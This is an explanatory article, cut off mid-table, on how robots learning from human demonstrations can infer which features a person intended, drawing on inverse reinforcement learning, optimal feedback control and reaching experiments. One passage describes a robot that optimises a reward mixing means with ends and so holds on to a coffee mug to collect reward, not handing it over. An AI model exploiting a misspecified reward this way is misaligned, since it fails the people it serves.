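# Inferring which aspects of a human demonstration reflect intent

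## Why a demonstration does not show what mattered

In learning from demonstration, or imitation learning, a person teaches a robot a task by performing it, usually several times. Sensors record the person's movements and the surrounding objects, and a program tries to infer from the recordings how the robot should do the same task, preferably in a slightly different setting. Manufacturers became interested in the early 1980s because programming robots by hand was tedious and costly. *Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) traces the field from there to humanoid robots. A persistent difficulty is that people care about only some aspects of what they do, and nothing in a recording marks which ones.

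Suppose a person carries a mug of coffee across a table to a colleague, curving around a laptop on the way. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a scene like this to list what a robot could conclude from a single demonstration: that it should avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, do both, or move in curves. If the mug also happened to travel a few centimetres above the table, the robot could conclude that it should keep the mug low. All of these fit the recording equally well, but they can lead to different behaviour once somebody moves the laptop. A robot that learned to move in curves might then carry the coffee over the keyboard.

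Even a few properties allow many possible preferences. In their simulations, Hwang and colleagues describe a trip by five properties (distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, plus the tilt of the mug). The simulated person can want more of each property, want less of it, or not care. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or 242 without the one in which the person cares about none of the properties. These combinations don't include how much the person minds a tilted mug compared with a nearby laptop.

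### Copying actions and inferring objectives

A *demonstration* is a person's performance of a task, recorded for a learner to learn from, such as one trip with the mug. A *feature* is a measurable property of the situation or the movement, such as the distance between the mug and the laptop. A feature is *task-relevant* if changing it alters how well the person meets the goal, and *task-irrelevant* otherwise. When the mug is full, its tilt is relevant and the colour of the tablecloth is not. Directions of deviation can also be relevant or irrelevant, and their relevance can change within one movement. *The Role of Variability in Human-Machine Interaction Experience* (2026) treats sideways drift as irrelevant halfway through a reach but relevant near the target, because it spoils the landing only there.

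A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "if the laptop is close on the left, move right". A *cost function* scores behaviour by how badly it serves the person's objective, for example by adding one point for every second the mug spends within 20 centimetres of the laptop. A *reward function* is a cost function with the sign reversed. Control engineers tend to write about cost functions, and computer scientists about reward functions.

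The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a policy to predict the person's action from the observed situation, without inferring what the person was trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, also known as inverse optimal control, tries to infer that objective. It assumes that the person's behaviour was optimal or nearly so, and searches for a reward function under which that would be true. The robot then derives its own policy from the reward. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a cloned policy remains valid as long as the mapping from situations to actions does, and an inferred reward remains valid as long as it represents the desired behaviour.

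A reward often transfers to a different robot better than the demonstrated movements do. A robot with differently jointed arms cannot reuse the person's arm movements, but it can still keep its distance from a laptop. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) mentions this kind of transfer between robots as a possible advantage. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, whose 2000 paper gave the field some of its first algorithms, argued that a reward function often also describes behaviour more concisely than a policy does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses this point in its review of the field.

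Neither method avoids the problem of deciding which features matter. Suppose that in every recording the laptop stands on the left, a lamp stands on the right, and the arm swings right. A behaviour-cloning program could learn "swing away from the laptop", "swing towards the lamp" or "swing right at the halfway point", and each rule would predict the recorded actions perfectly. Accidents of training determine which rule it learns, and the difference shows only after someone rearranges the table.

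Inverse reinforcement learning meets the same problem one level up. Researchers usually write the reward of a whole trip as a weighted sum of features,

R = θ₁ × (feature 1) + θ₂ × (feature 2) + …,

and look for the weights θ. In one standard version, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out, the right weights are those under which an optimal robot would accumulate the same feature totals, on average, as the person did. Somebody has to supply the list of features first, and a wish that is missing from the list has no weights that express it.

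Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who wants a robot to carry cups close to the table, when none of the robot's candidate objectives includes height above the table. The robot will then treat the person's guidance as evidence about something else. Their method lets the robot detect when none of its candidate objectives explains the guidance well, but they concede that guidance toward a missing objective can look like slightly noisy guidance toward one of the candidates.

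Adding features to the list doesn't solve the problem either, because each new feature brings more sets of weights that fit the same few trips. Hwang and colleagues similarly object that methods which learn rewards from raw measurements, without a list, need many demonstrations before they stop relying on irrelevant details.

### Two objectives behind one path

People are inconsistent, so much of this work softens the assumption of optimality. In the *noisily rational* model, a person chooses a trajectory τ (the whole path from start to finish) with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

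p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R(τ′)),

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that the person could have taken. Good trajectories are likely, and bad ones are rare without being impossible. Bobu and colleagues also include a multiplier, β, which sets how strongly the reward governs the choice. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the choices approach perfect optimality.

Two objectives can produce the same behaviour. In an invented example, the laptop and the colleague are on opposite sides of a table, 120 centimetres apart, and the person can move the mug along one of three lanes, which are 30, 60 and 90 centimetres from the laptop. Distance is measured in units of 30 centimetres, and β is 1. One candidate reward is the distance from the laptop, and the other is *minus* the distance from the colleague.

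| Lane | Reward for avoiding the laptop | Reward for staying near the colleague | Probability under either reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the laptop | 1 | −3 | 9% |
| Middle | 2 | −2 | 24% |
| By the colleague | 3 | −1 | 67% |

In each row, the second reward is four less than the first. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(−4), which cancels, so both rewards give the same percentages. A reward that mixes the two objectives equally gives the same percentages too. So when the person takes the lane by the colleague, the trip is 67% likely whether they were avoiding the laptop, staying near the colleague, or doing a bit of both. Even a hundred more trips in the same room would not show which it was.

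This is a failure of *identifiability*, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not single out one explanation. The problem is worse if we assume the demonstrator is strictly optimal. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* points out that a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Under the noisily rational model, zero reward predicts that the demonstrator takes each lane a third of the time, so a long run of trips down the same lane is strong evidence against it. But this model does not break the tie in the table.

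Changing where the colleague sits can separate the two explanations. If the colleague is at the end of the table, about equally far from all three lanes, "stay near the colleague" makes each lane 33% likely, while "avoid the laptop" still makes the far lane 67% likely. Ten trips in a row down the far lane then favour the laptop explanation by about a thousand to one. Roboticists deliberately vary demonstrations in this way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) describes teaching a robot both to avoid a laptop and to stay near a table. Some demonstrations started close to the table and went around the laptop, some were so far from the laptop that only the table mattered, and in others both mattered. An ordinary user who just wants the coffee delivered is unlikely to plan demonstrations that carefully.

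### What to imitate

In the early 2000s, roboticists named this problem "what to imitate". *Discovering optimal imitation strategies* (Billard, Epars and colleagues, 2004) listed it as one of three questions an imitating robot has to answer, along with how and when to imitate. Others added whom to imitate. The paper noted that earlier work had mostly dealt with how. Programmers had decided in advance which part of a demonstration the robot should reproduce, such as the path of an object or the angles of the arm, and the robot had to reproduce it precisely.

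*Challenges in Building Robots That Imitate People* (Breazeal and Scassellati, 2002) illustrates the question of what to imitate with a man showing a robot how to open a jar. He sets the jar down near the robot, rubs his hands together and begins to unscrew the lid. Partway through, he stops to wipe his brow and check on the robot, then continues. The twisting is the task, the look at the robot is part of the teaching but not of opening the jar, and the brow-wiping is part of neither. A human onlooker can easily tell these apart, but in a log of joint angles the brow-wiping is just another arm movement.

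In *The question of 'what to imitate'*, the psychologists Carpenter and Call (2007) argue that a robot should often copy an action only if the actor intended it and it was relevant or essential to the task. If an actor walks up to a lever and pushes it with his foot, the robot should perhaps use its foot too. If the actor's arms are broken, the robot may do better to use its hands, even though the foot movement could be identical in both cases.

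In engineering terms, the answer to "what to imitate" is a cost function. Billard and colleagues call it a metric of imitation, a set of weights for how much it matters to reproduce each component of a skill, and they describe it as a way to express the user's intentions in numbers. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for something very similar. In both cases, the weights have to be inferred from the demonstrations.

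### The variability hypothesis

Several demonstrations might show what mattered even if one cannot, because the differences between them may follow a pattern. In *On Learning the Statistical Representation of a Task* (Calinon, Guenter and Billard, 2006), a person guided a robot's arm through a chess move five times. The paths towards the piece varied widely, since the hand can approach from almost any direction. Once the hand held the piece and was pushing it past its neighbours, the paths hardly differed. A natural interpretation is that precision mattered where the paths varied least.

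That reading generalises to the *variability hypothesis*, according to which demonstrators intend the features they keep constant across repetitions and not those they let vary. Billard and colleagues had already adopted the first half, treating a movement's invariants as its relevant features. Their demonstrator repeated each task five times to make the intended feature stand out, for instance by always moving the same box, regardless of the hand used or the direction of movement. Motor control theory also supports the hypothesis through the minimal intervention principle, under which an optimal controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the goal.

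A program can apply this hypothesis using covariance and precision. *Covariance* describes how much quantities vary and how they vary together. Suppose that over many trips, the mug's height as it passes the laptop has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, and its sideways position has one of 10 centimetres. The variances are 1 and 100, and if the mug tends to rise when it swings wide, the covariance between the two is positive. *Precision* is the inverse of covariance, so it is large where variation is small. If height and sideways position vary independently, their precisions are 1 and 0.01, and a learner that used precision to measure importance would weight an error in height a hundred times as heavily as the same error in sideways position.

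Whether a movement looks steady across demonstrations depends on what one measures. Calinon, Guenter and Billard describe another task from the same laboratory in *On Learning, Representing and Generalizing a Task in a Humanoid Robot*. A hand picks up a ball from a different place each time and drops it into a fixed basket. The hand has to be in the right position relative to the ball when it grasps, and in the right position in the room when it lets go. A program that tracked only one of these positions would miss what matters in the other step.

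*Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) uses this hypothesis to score how well a robot has performed a task. The method first finds the directions in which 30 successful runs barely vary, such as the alignment of a peg with its hole. Directions with more spread, such as the rotation of a cube placed on a target, carry no penalty. Across seven simulated tasks, the method recovered the expected constraints with 94% accuracy. However, the runs came from a scripted planner, which the experimenters had set to vary the free movements while preserving grasping, insertion and placement. The result is good evidence that statistics can recover this pattern when it is present, but it does not show whether people produce it.

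For human demonstrators, both halves of the hypothesis compete with other explanations. A feature may hold steady because nothing in the demonstrations caused it to change. If nobody moves the laptop, or an obstacle sits at the far edge of the table, the demonstrations contain no information about how to handle it. Habit can have the same effect (some people always pick up a mug with the right hand), and so can physical limits, as with the man who has broken arms. Demonstrators can also handle a feature well by luck while neglecting it. In simulations reported in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), demonstrators who ignored the mug's height above the table still produced data from which a robot learned to do well, possibly because paths that served the other features happened to stay low.

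Demonstrations also vary because hand movements are noisy, people try things out, and they may switch between several equally good strategies. In the human demonstrations collected for *RoboWits* (2026), a set of robot puzzles, 50 recordings of a task called Hold Cup contained 34 different orders of contact, and the most common order appeared only five times. In a task with dominoes, 48% of the demonstrations used the left arm and 48% the right. Despite this large variance, the choice of arm can still matter from one moment to the next, because a movement halfway between the two strategies may not work at all.

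The demonstrator may also care about a feature but fail to attend to it. Merker and colleagues describe someone who concentrates on keeping a coffee cup upright and avoiding collisions, and whose distance from the laptop therefore varies widely, even though that distance matters to them. To model this, they replace the single β of the noisily rational model with one for each feature, so that a feature's influence on behaviour is its importance multiplied by the attention it gets. When a feature gets no attention, the recordings are equally likely whatever its importance, so the robot cannot tell from them whether the person forgot about the laptop or does not mind where it is. Merker and colleagues therefore treat wide variation in a feature as a reason for the robot to ask about it in words.

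## Why optimal control leaves harmless deviations uncorrected

The variability hypothesis works only if people correct the deviations that matter and leave the others alone. The minimal intervention principle gives a reason for them to do this, even though someone who can steer a mug past a laptop to within a centimetre could presumably be just as precise everywhere else. Under realistic assumptions about muscles, the extra precision can even make the task go worse.

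### Repetition without repetition

The principle grew out of a puzzle about skilled movement. The Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein photographed people hammering, including professional blacksmiths striking a chisel. *Forward to Bernstein* traces this work to a 1923 paper. *Analysis of Accuracy in Pointing with Redundant Hand-held Tools* recounts that the path of the hammer's tip varied less from one blow to the next than the path of any joint in the arm that held it. If each joint erred independently, the errors would tend to add up along the arm and the tip would be the least consistent part, so the joints must have been compensating for one another.

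People can repeat a task without repeating the same movements because the body has more moving parts than most tasks need. Bernstein called this "repetition without repetition". *Movements that are Both Variable and Optimal* gives the example of putting the tip of the index finger at one point in space, which a person can do with infinitely many combinations of joint angles.

In the 1990s, movement scientists turned the observation into a measurement, the *uncontrolled manifold* method. A hammer's position varies in centimetres and an elbow's angle in degrees, which makes them hard to compare directly, so the method measures all variation in joint angles. For example, when an arm draws on a table top, the angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist determine the two coordinates of the hand. With three angles and two coordinates, there is one way to change the angles together without moving the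 hand. The postures that share a hand position form the uncontrolled manifold for that position.

For a small change Δθ in the angles, the hand moves by approximately JΔθ, where the matrix J lists how far each joint moves the hand in each direction. Changes for which JΔθ = 0 leave the hand in place. An analyst takes the average posture at one moment of the movement, measures how each repetition departs from it, and splits every departure into a part that leaves the hand in place (Δθ∥) and a part that moves it (Δθ⊥). With n joint angles, d hand coordinates and N repetitions, the two variances are

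V∥ = Σ|Δθ∥|² / ((n − d)N)

V⊥ = Σ|Δθ⊥|² / (dN).

Dividing by n − d and d, the numbers of independent directions of each kind, keeps either variance from being larger just because it covers more directions. If V∥ is clearly larger than V⊥, most of the joint variation cancels out at the hand, and the analyst concludes that the person was controlling the hand's position. The same test works for any other quantity that depends on the joint angles.

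In an early application, nine young adults stood up from a chair. Their joints varied much more in ways that left the body's centre of mass in place than in ways that shifted it. This held when they stood up normally, in ski boots, and onto a narrow padded block. The height of the head varied about as little as its horizontal position, but after the person had left the seat, only the horizontal position showed signs of control. Towards the end of the movement, the legs and trunk are nearly straight, so small changes in the joints barely affect the head's height. Geometry alone could therefore keep that height steady, and a learner that inferred intent only from the spread of head heights would miss this.

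### Tracking a path or pursuing a goal

Many models of movement, like many robots, work in two stages. A planner first chooses one of the paths that would achieve the goal. *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of such models, describes some that choose the smoothest hand path and others that choose the smoothest joint torques. A second process then tracks the chosen path and corrects any departure from it.

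Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, argue that this arrangement cannot explain movements like those of the blacksmiths. Once a path replaces the goal, the tracking process has no information about which departures from the path would spoil the result, so it would correct a harmless shift of the elbow as readily as a miss with the hammer.

*Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002) sets out the alternative, *optimal feedback control*, for neuroscientists. A feedback controller is a rule that converts the body's current state, as estimated from the senses, into muscle commands. The optimal controller is the rule with the lowest expected cost, given noise in the muscles and senses. It doesn't contain a planned path. If a gust of wind moves the hand, the controller steers it along the best route from its new position, which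 may never rejoin the old one. An average path exists only in the sense that someone could record many movements and average them.

### Two hands that must meet

A small invented example shows the difference. Two hands can slide along a line, and they have to end up at the same place, wherever that happens to be. Their positions are x₁ and x₂. At each step, the controller chooses movements u₁ and u₂ to minimise

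(x₁ − x₂)² + u₁² + u₂²,

where the positions are those after the movement. The first term penalises the gap between the hands and the other two penalise effort. The controller looks only one step ahead.

If the gap is d before the movement, it will be d + u₁ − u₂ afterwards. Setting the derivatives of the cost to zero gives u₁ = −d/3 and u₂ = d/3, so each hand moves a third of the way towards the other. Hands at 10 and 4 centimetres move to 8 and 6, which shrinks the gap from 6 centimetres to 2 and leaves the sum of the positions at 14. Closing the gap completely would give a cost of 18, all from effort, while stopping short gives 12, with 8 from effort and 4 from the remaining gap. The commands depend only on d, so if both hands drift 5 centimetres to the right, the controller does not correct the drift.

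Now suppose each hand also suffers a random error with a variance of 1 at every step. The errors of the two hands are independent, so together they add 2 to the variance of the gap. Shrinking the gap to a third divides its existing variance by nine. The variance V of the gap therefore settles where

V = V/9 + 2, which gives V = 2.25.

Nothing reduces the variance of the sum, so it grows by 2 at every step and reaches 20 after ten steps if the hands started from the same positions each time. Someone who recorded many repetitions would find the hands close together but in a different place each time, and could correctly infer that only the gap between them mattered. In the terms of the uncontrolled manifold method, V∥ is 10 and V⊥ is about 1.1.

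A controller that tracks a plan can keep the gap just as small, but only with more effort. Suppose the plan is for both hands to stay at zero. To hold the variance of the gap at 2.25 by correcting each hand separately, the tracker must remove two-thirds of each hand's deviation at every step. Its effort, u₁² + u₂², then averages 1 per step, compared with 0.5 for the first controller. The extra 0.5 goes into keeping the sum of the positions near zero, which doesn't help with the task.

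With real muscles, correcting a harmless deviation can also make the task go worse, because muscle noise grows with the size of the command (*signal-dependent noise*). Suppose the error in each movement has a standard deviation of 20% of its length, and both hands have drifted 3 centimetres to the right of the plan while staying exactly together. The tracker moves each hand back by 2 centimetres, which adds an error of about 0.4 centimetres to each. The gap between the hands was zero, and it now has a standard deviation of nearly 0.6 centimetres.

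The example also shows that variance is only a loose measure of importance. If the penalty on effort rises tenfold, perhaps because the person is tired, the controller leaves five-sixths of the gap at each step and the variance settles at about 6.5 instead of 2.25, even though the person cares about the gap as much as before. Any method that infers what a person cares about from their movements therefore has to account for effort and noise as well as the goal.

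### The general argument

Todorov and Jordan derive the same behaviour for a large class of movements. In their model, a vector x describes the state of the body, including positions, velocities and muscle forces, and a vector u contains the commands to the muscles. Over a short time dt, the state changes by

dx = (a(x) + Bu) dt + C₁u dε₁ + … + Cₖu dεₖ.

The term a(x) describes how the body would move without a command, as when a moving arm coasts. The matrix B converts commands into changes of state. The command multiplies each small random shock dε, so doubling the command doubles the standard deviation of the noise. B and the C matrices can depend on the state and the time.

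The cost at each moment is q(x) + ½uᵀRu. The function q measures how badly the state x serves the task. The second term penalizes effort, and the matrix R sets how heavily each command in u is penalized.

The controller, though, needs the *cost-to-go*, v(x), which is the lowest expected total cost from state x to the end of the task. A hand that is 10 centimetres off course has a low cost-to-go early in a reach if there is plenty of time for a gentle correction, but a high one just before the end.

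An optimal controller picks the command that minimises the immediate effort plus the expected change in cost-to-go. The parts of this total that depend on u are

uᵀBᵀg + ½uᵀZu, where Z = R + C₁ᵀHC₁ + … + CₖᵀHCₖ.

Here g is the gradient of the cost-to-go, which gives its slope in every direction, and H is its Hessian, a matrix that gives its curvature. The best command is

u* = −Z⁻¹Bᵀg.

The muscles should push the state toward lower cost-to-go, and push less hard where effort is heavily penalized or noise does more harm. The harm from noise depends on the curvature of the cost-to-go, because at a sharply curved minimum a random shock in any direction raises the cost.

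Suppose that on one repetition, the body's state is x̄ + Δx, where x̄ is the average state at that moment. Todorov and Jordan call the deviation Δx *redundant* if it leaves the cost-to-go, the cost of the rest of the movement, unchanged. Geometry alone could define redundancy at the end of a reach, when any posture with the fingertip on the target is as good as another. Halfway there, the fingertip shouldn't be on the target yet, so a definition based on cost-to-go is more useful.

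To second order, the deviation changes the cost-to-go by

v(x̄ + Δx) − v(x̄) ≈ Δxᵀg + ½ΔxᵀHΔx.

The printed paper omits the ½. The gradient at the new state is approximately g + HΔx, so the command moves the state at a rate of

−BZ⁻¹Bᵀ(g + HΔx).

Where g = 0, such as on the floor of a valley, a deviation Δx adds ½ΔxᵀHΔx to the cost, and the command's effect is −BZ⁻¹BᵀHΔx. Both expressions are zero if HΔx = 0. The deviations that satisfy this condition make up the *null space* of H, the directions in which the valley floor is flat. They add no cost and the controller does not correct them, which is the exact form of the minimal intervention principle.

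The two-hand example fits this pattern. Its cost-to-go is (x₁ − x₂)²/3 plus a constant for the noise. The gradient is zero whenever the hands are together, and moving both by the same amount is a deviation in the null space of the Hessian.

Because the ½ is missing, the change in cost and the correction both appear to depend on the same vector, g + HΔx, and Todorov and Jordan conclude that costly deviations attract corrections in general. With the ½ restored, the two vectors match (apart from a factor of two) only where the gradient is zero. Where the cost has a constant slope, for instance, a deviation can raise the cost without changing the command, because the slope is the same with or without the deviation. A deviation also goes uncorrected, however much it raises the cost, if the muscles cannot push the state in that direction.

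So the algebra allows for exceptions and covers only small deviations. It also doesn't show how closely the cost-to-go resembles the task cost, or how the states are distributed after many commands. To find out, Todorov and Jordan generated 100 random control problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, signal-dependent noise and imperfect sensing. They computed a controller for each and tested deviations in 100 random directions at every time step, scaled to the typical spread of the states.

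At every stage of the movement, the controller tended to correct deviations more strongly when they had a higher cost. The cost-to-go also had a similar shape to the task cost, and states varied less in directions where the task cost was larger. This last result is the closest the theory comes to the variability hypothesis, but it is a correlation, so a feature that varies little in a particular problem could still be unimportant.

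Linear dynamics and quadratic costs keep the calculations manageable but make the model less realistic. Todorov acknowledges elsewhere that muscles and joints are generally nonlinear and that people's criteria for good performance are unlikely to be quadratic throughout. The standard theory for linear-quadratic problems also assumes that noise stays the same size whatever the command. Todorov considers this a particularly serious defect, since several well-studied features of movement, including structured variability, are linked to noise that grows with the command. The random problems were solved with a modified method that allows for such noise.

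### Simulated hands and real ones

In one of Todorov and Jordan's simulations, a more realistic version of the two hands, two masses started 20 centimetres apart and had to stop at the same place, but the task did not specify where. Each mass weighed a kilogram, the movement lasted half a second, and sensory information arrived 50 milliseconds late, according to the supplementary notes to Todorov and Jordan's *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*. The masses always stopped close together, but where they stopped varied substantially. In a second version, the masses started together and had to stop with their midpoint at zero. The pattern of variation changed to fit the new goal, so the masses could now end up far apart as long as they were on opposite sides of zero and about equally far from it.

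In another simulation, a single mass moved along an S-shaped route through two intermediate targets, or *via points*, to a third target where it had to stop. Its path varied least at the via points. Todorov and Jordan then modelled a smaller via point by increasing the penalty for missing it, and the path varied less there. Roboticists saw the same pattern when a person guided a robot's arm through a chess move. The approach varied, but the push was precise.

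Todorov and Jordan tested the prediction by having people move a hand through either 5 or 21 targets. The 21 targets left little freedom of movement between targets. If people track a planned path, the number of targets should matter only through its effect on the plan. If they correct only the errors that would make them miss a target, then with a few widely spaced targets their paths should vary less at the targets than between them.

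The second pattern appeared when the number of targets increased from 5 to 21. Variance rose at each of the original intermediate targets and fell midway between them, as one would expect if being more precise in one place makes people less precise elsewhere.

The average movement also differed between the two conditions, taking 1.52 seconds with 5 targets and 1.66 seconds with 21, and this might have explained the difference in variance. To test this, Todorov and Jordan built a tracking controller for each condition and adjusted it to reproduce the observed average path, speed and duration. The faster movement did make the 5-target tracker noisier, but by about the same amount all along the path. The trackers did not reproduce the rise and fall of variance around the targets. This is good evidence against simple tracking of a fixed path, though a tracker that corrected deviations more strongly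 on some parts of the path than on others might do better.

They also reanalysed an older experiment in which 8 people either moved through 6 targets or traced a smooth curve. To measure how unevenly the variance was spread along a path, they divided the difference between the largest and smallest variance by the mean variance. The result averaged 2.10 for the targets and 1.43 for the curves. This comparison is less direct because the average movements in the two conditions did not match, but it covered six arrangements of targets and eight curves, so one peculiar shape is unlikely to explain the difference.

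People tracing a curve are supposed to follow all of it, but their variance was still far from even, as the figure of 1.43 shows. Hands tend to vary more where they move faster, because faster movement takes larger commands, which bring more noise. A learner that always treated high variance as a sign that the person didn't care about that part of the movement would misread this demonstration.

The pattern also doesn't prove that people are correcting errors as they go. In simulations for *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning*, an arm pointing at a line varied mostly along the line without any sensory feedback, because it tensed opposing muscles in advance to stiffen itself by a suitable amount. Whether people correct errors or stiffen their arms in advance may not matter much for a robot trying to learn what the person wanted, since the variation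 still follows the task. A bigger problem is that the pattern faded with practice when Osu, Morishige and colleagues (2015) repeated the via-point task in *Practice reduces task relevant variance modulation and forms nominal trajectory*.

### Features that matter only later

Even a perfectly optimal demonstrator holds some features steady without caring about them for their own sake. This is because corrections follow the cost-to-go, which includes every later cost as well as the present one. In the linear problems that Todorov and Jordan simulated, a matrix Sₜ describes the shape of the cost-to-go at time t, and one computes it backwards from the end of the movement:

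Sₜ = Qₜ + AᵀSₜ₊₁(A − BLₜ).

Qₜ is the task cost at time t. The second term passes later costs back to the present, so Sₜ can be large even when Qₜ is zero. This term depends on A, which describes how the state would change without a command, and on the feedback gain Lₜ, which sets how strongly the controller corrects a deviation.

Suppose a hand is 12 centimetres to one side of its target with three steps left, and only its final position counts. The cost is the square of the final miss plus the square of each movement. The optimal controller corrects a quarter of the error in the first step, a third of what remains in the second and half of what remains in the third, so the hand goes from 12 centimetres off target to 9, then 6, then 3. The errors of 9 and 6 centimetres add nothing to the cost themselves. The controller corrects early only to avoid a larger correction at the end.

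A person may also control one feature only because it affects another that matters later. For example, someone bringing coffee to a colleague might always carry the mug with its handle pointing forwards so that the colleague can take hold of it on arrival. The handle's angle hardly varies during the trip, so a learner that weighted features by their precision would give it a large weight, even though the angle is only a means of letting the colleague take the mug. If the next mug is going to the dishwasher, a robot with the learned weight might twist its arm into an awkward position to keep the handle facing forwards, although nobody there needs to take hold of it.

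Errors of this kind can be more serious than wasted effort. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) points out that reward functions, whether people write them or programs learn them, often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. The paper gives a simple example in which a system that optimises a reward with even a slight mixture does badly by the true one. The example is meant to show what makes some environments especially sensitive to this mistake, so it doesn't follow that every small mixture is dangerous. In the mug case, a robot that earned a little reward for every second the handle pointed the right way could collect more by holding on to the coffee than by handing it over.

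As with the laptop and the colleague, more trips of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two explanations. The robot would need to see the person carry a mug to somewhere like the dishwasher, where nobody has to take hold of it.

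## Whether people leave task-irrelevant variation uncorrected

An optimal controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the goal. People may not do the same, because they have reflexes and habits as well as goals and are often still learning the task. Researchers have therefore given people tasks with a known goal and watched which deviations they correct. Many of these experiments use a target that is much longer in one direction than in the other, so that reaching any point along its length achieves the goal.

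### Pushing a reaching hand

When a person reaches forwards to a bar that lies across the path of the hand, drifting a few centimetres sideways does no harm if the bar is wide but causes a miss if it is narrow. Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott used this design in 2012, with an exoskeleton that pushed on the arm during the reach. Keyser, Ramakers and colleagues (2018), in *Task‐dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching*, recount that the same push produced different corrections for different targets. Kawano, Kouzaki and Hagio (2024), in *Generalization in de novo learning of virtual upper limb movements*, write that in such experiments a pushed hand usually heads back towards a small round target, but carries on to some nearby point along the target if it is a bar.

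A push also moves the arm, which makes it hard to separate the person's response from the push itself. Keyser and colleagues avoided this problem by vibrating the tendons of the upper arm. Vibration makes a muscle seem longer than it is, so the person corrects a deviation that hasn't happened. Nine people each made 600 reaches of 20 centimetres to a target that was either 1 centimetre or more than 30 centimetres wide. On the trials with vibration, the robot handle kept the hand in a straight channel, and a sensor measured how hard the person pressed against the channel's walls.

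People pressed less hard when the target was wide. When they reached away from the body, vibrating the biceps produced an average force of 3.6 newtons with the narrow target and 2.3 with the wide one. When they reached towards the body, vibrating the triceps produced 2.4 and 1.5 newtons for the same targets. The difference in force appeared about 100 milliseconds after the vibration began, which is probably too soon for a deliberate decision.

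These results support the minimal intervention principle, but not in its strictest form. Almost two-thirds of the correction remained, even though a sideways error of 10 centimetres would not have mattered with the wide target. Earlier studies that disturbed vision or the sense of balance found similar reductions of 40% and 33% for wide targets.

The spread of undisturbed reaches was an even poorer guide to what the task allowed. The sideways position where the hand stopped had a standard deviation of 0.6 centimetres for the narrow target and 0.9 for the wide one. The spread was only 1.5 times as large for the wide target, although that target was at least 30 times as wide. A learner that measured importance by precision (the inverse of variance) would estimate that sideways accuracy mattered 44% as much for the wide target as for the narrow one.

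It would at least get the order right, since all nine people varied more with the wide target. But a demonstrator usually has one goal, and a robot given only the reaches to the wide target would have recordings of a hand that nearly always stopped within 2 centimetres of the same place. Those recordings wouldn't show that the hand could have stopped farther to either side and still hit the target.

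Esfandiari, Razavizadeh and Stenner (2022), in *Can moving in a redundant workspace accelerate motor adaptation?*, tested whether people vary more in whichever dimension the goal leaves free. The 33 people in their analysis reached for arcs in one session and for lines pointing away from the starting position in another. An arc fixes how far the hand must go but leaves its direction fairly free, and a line does the opposite. People varied more in direction with the arcs and more in distance with the lines. Because everyone reached for both, the difference cannot be due to some people being steadier than others.

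However, the experimenters told participants that it didn't matter where along the target they stopped, and gave them feedback only about errors in the other direction. Keyser and colleagues also hid sideways errors when the target was wide. Some of the extra spread may therefore have come from participants not seeing the errors, rather than not minding them. In an ordinary demonstration, such as carrying a mug across a table, the person can see the mug drift in every direction.

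### Goals that change during a movement

People can also change mid-movement which deviations they correct. In *Continuous Tracking of Task Parameters Tunes Reaching Control Online* (De Comite, Crevecoeur and Lefèvre, 2022), 14 people reached for a target that was 30 centimetres wide when they set off. On some trials the target stayed that wide, while on others it shrank to 2.5 centimetres at once or narrowed gradually, at either 30 or 45.8 centimetres per second. On about half the trials, a robot pushed the hand sideways roughly a tenth of a second after the reach began.

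The push moved the hand furthest when the target stayed wide and least when it shrank at once. When the target shrank gradually, the deviation was in between, and it was slightly smaller at the faster of the two rates. Ten other people showed much the same pattern in a second experiment with a weaker, later push.

When the push came in the first experiment, the slowly narrowing target was still about 27 centimetres wide and the faster one nearly 26, so a few centimetres of drift would have been harmless at that moment. But by the end of the longest permitted reach, 600 milliseconds, the targets would have narrowed to 12 and 2.5 centimetres. People were therefore correcting for how likely the deviation was to make them miss later, as optimal feedback control predicts.

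This makes the timing of a correction hard to interpret without knowing what the person expected. If a colleague starts to slide a laptop across the table, someone carrying a mug may steer away while the laptop is still at a safe distance. A robot that considered only the objects' current positions would see a correction for no apparent reason.

### Drift from one attempt to the next

People also correct between movements, by adjusting where they aim. In 2013, van Beers, Brenner and Smeets had people reach for a long thin line and showed them where the hand had stopped each time. Roth, Buggeln and colleagues (2024) report in *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait* that each endpoint tended to be close to the one before along the line, so the endpoints wandered slowly over many attempts. This happened much less across the line, where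 errors counted.

Van Beers and colleagues attributed the drift to noise in planning. Each time a person plans a movement, the aim shifts slightly by chance. The person sees misses across the line and corrects the aim, but doesn't do this along the line, so the shifts accumulate there. This is good evidence for the minimal intervention principle. It also means that successive demonstrations are not independent samples, although simple estimates of covariance assume they are.

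An invented example shows how misleading a short series can be. A person repeatedly puts a mug down on a long line, and it doesn't matter where along the line it lands. Each placement has a random error with a variance of 1 square centimetre both along and across the line. The person's aim also shifts at random between placements, with a variance of 0.09 square centimetres in each direction. The person corrects only for misses across the line, moving the aim back by 20% of each miss.

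| Placements in a row | Expected variance along the line | Expected variance across the line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 1.4 |

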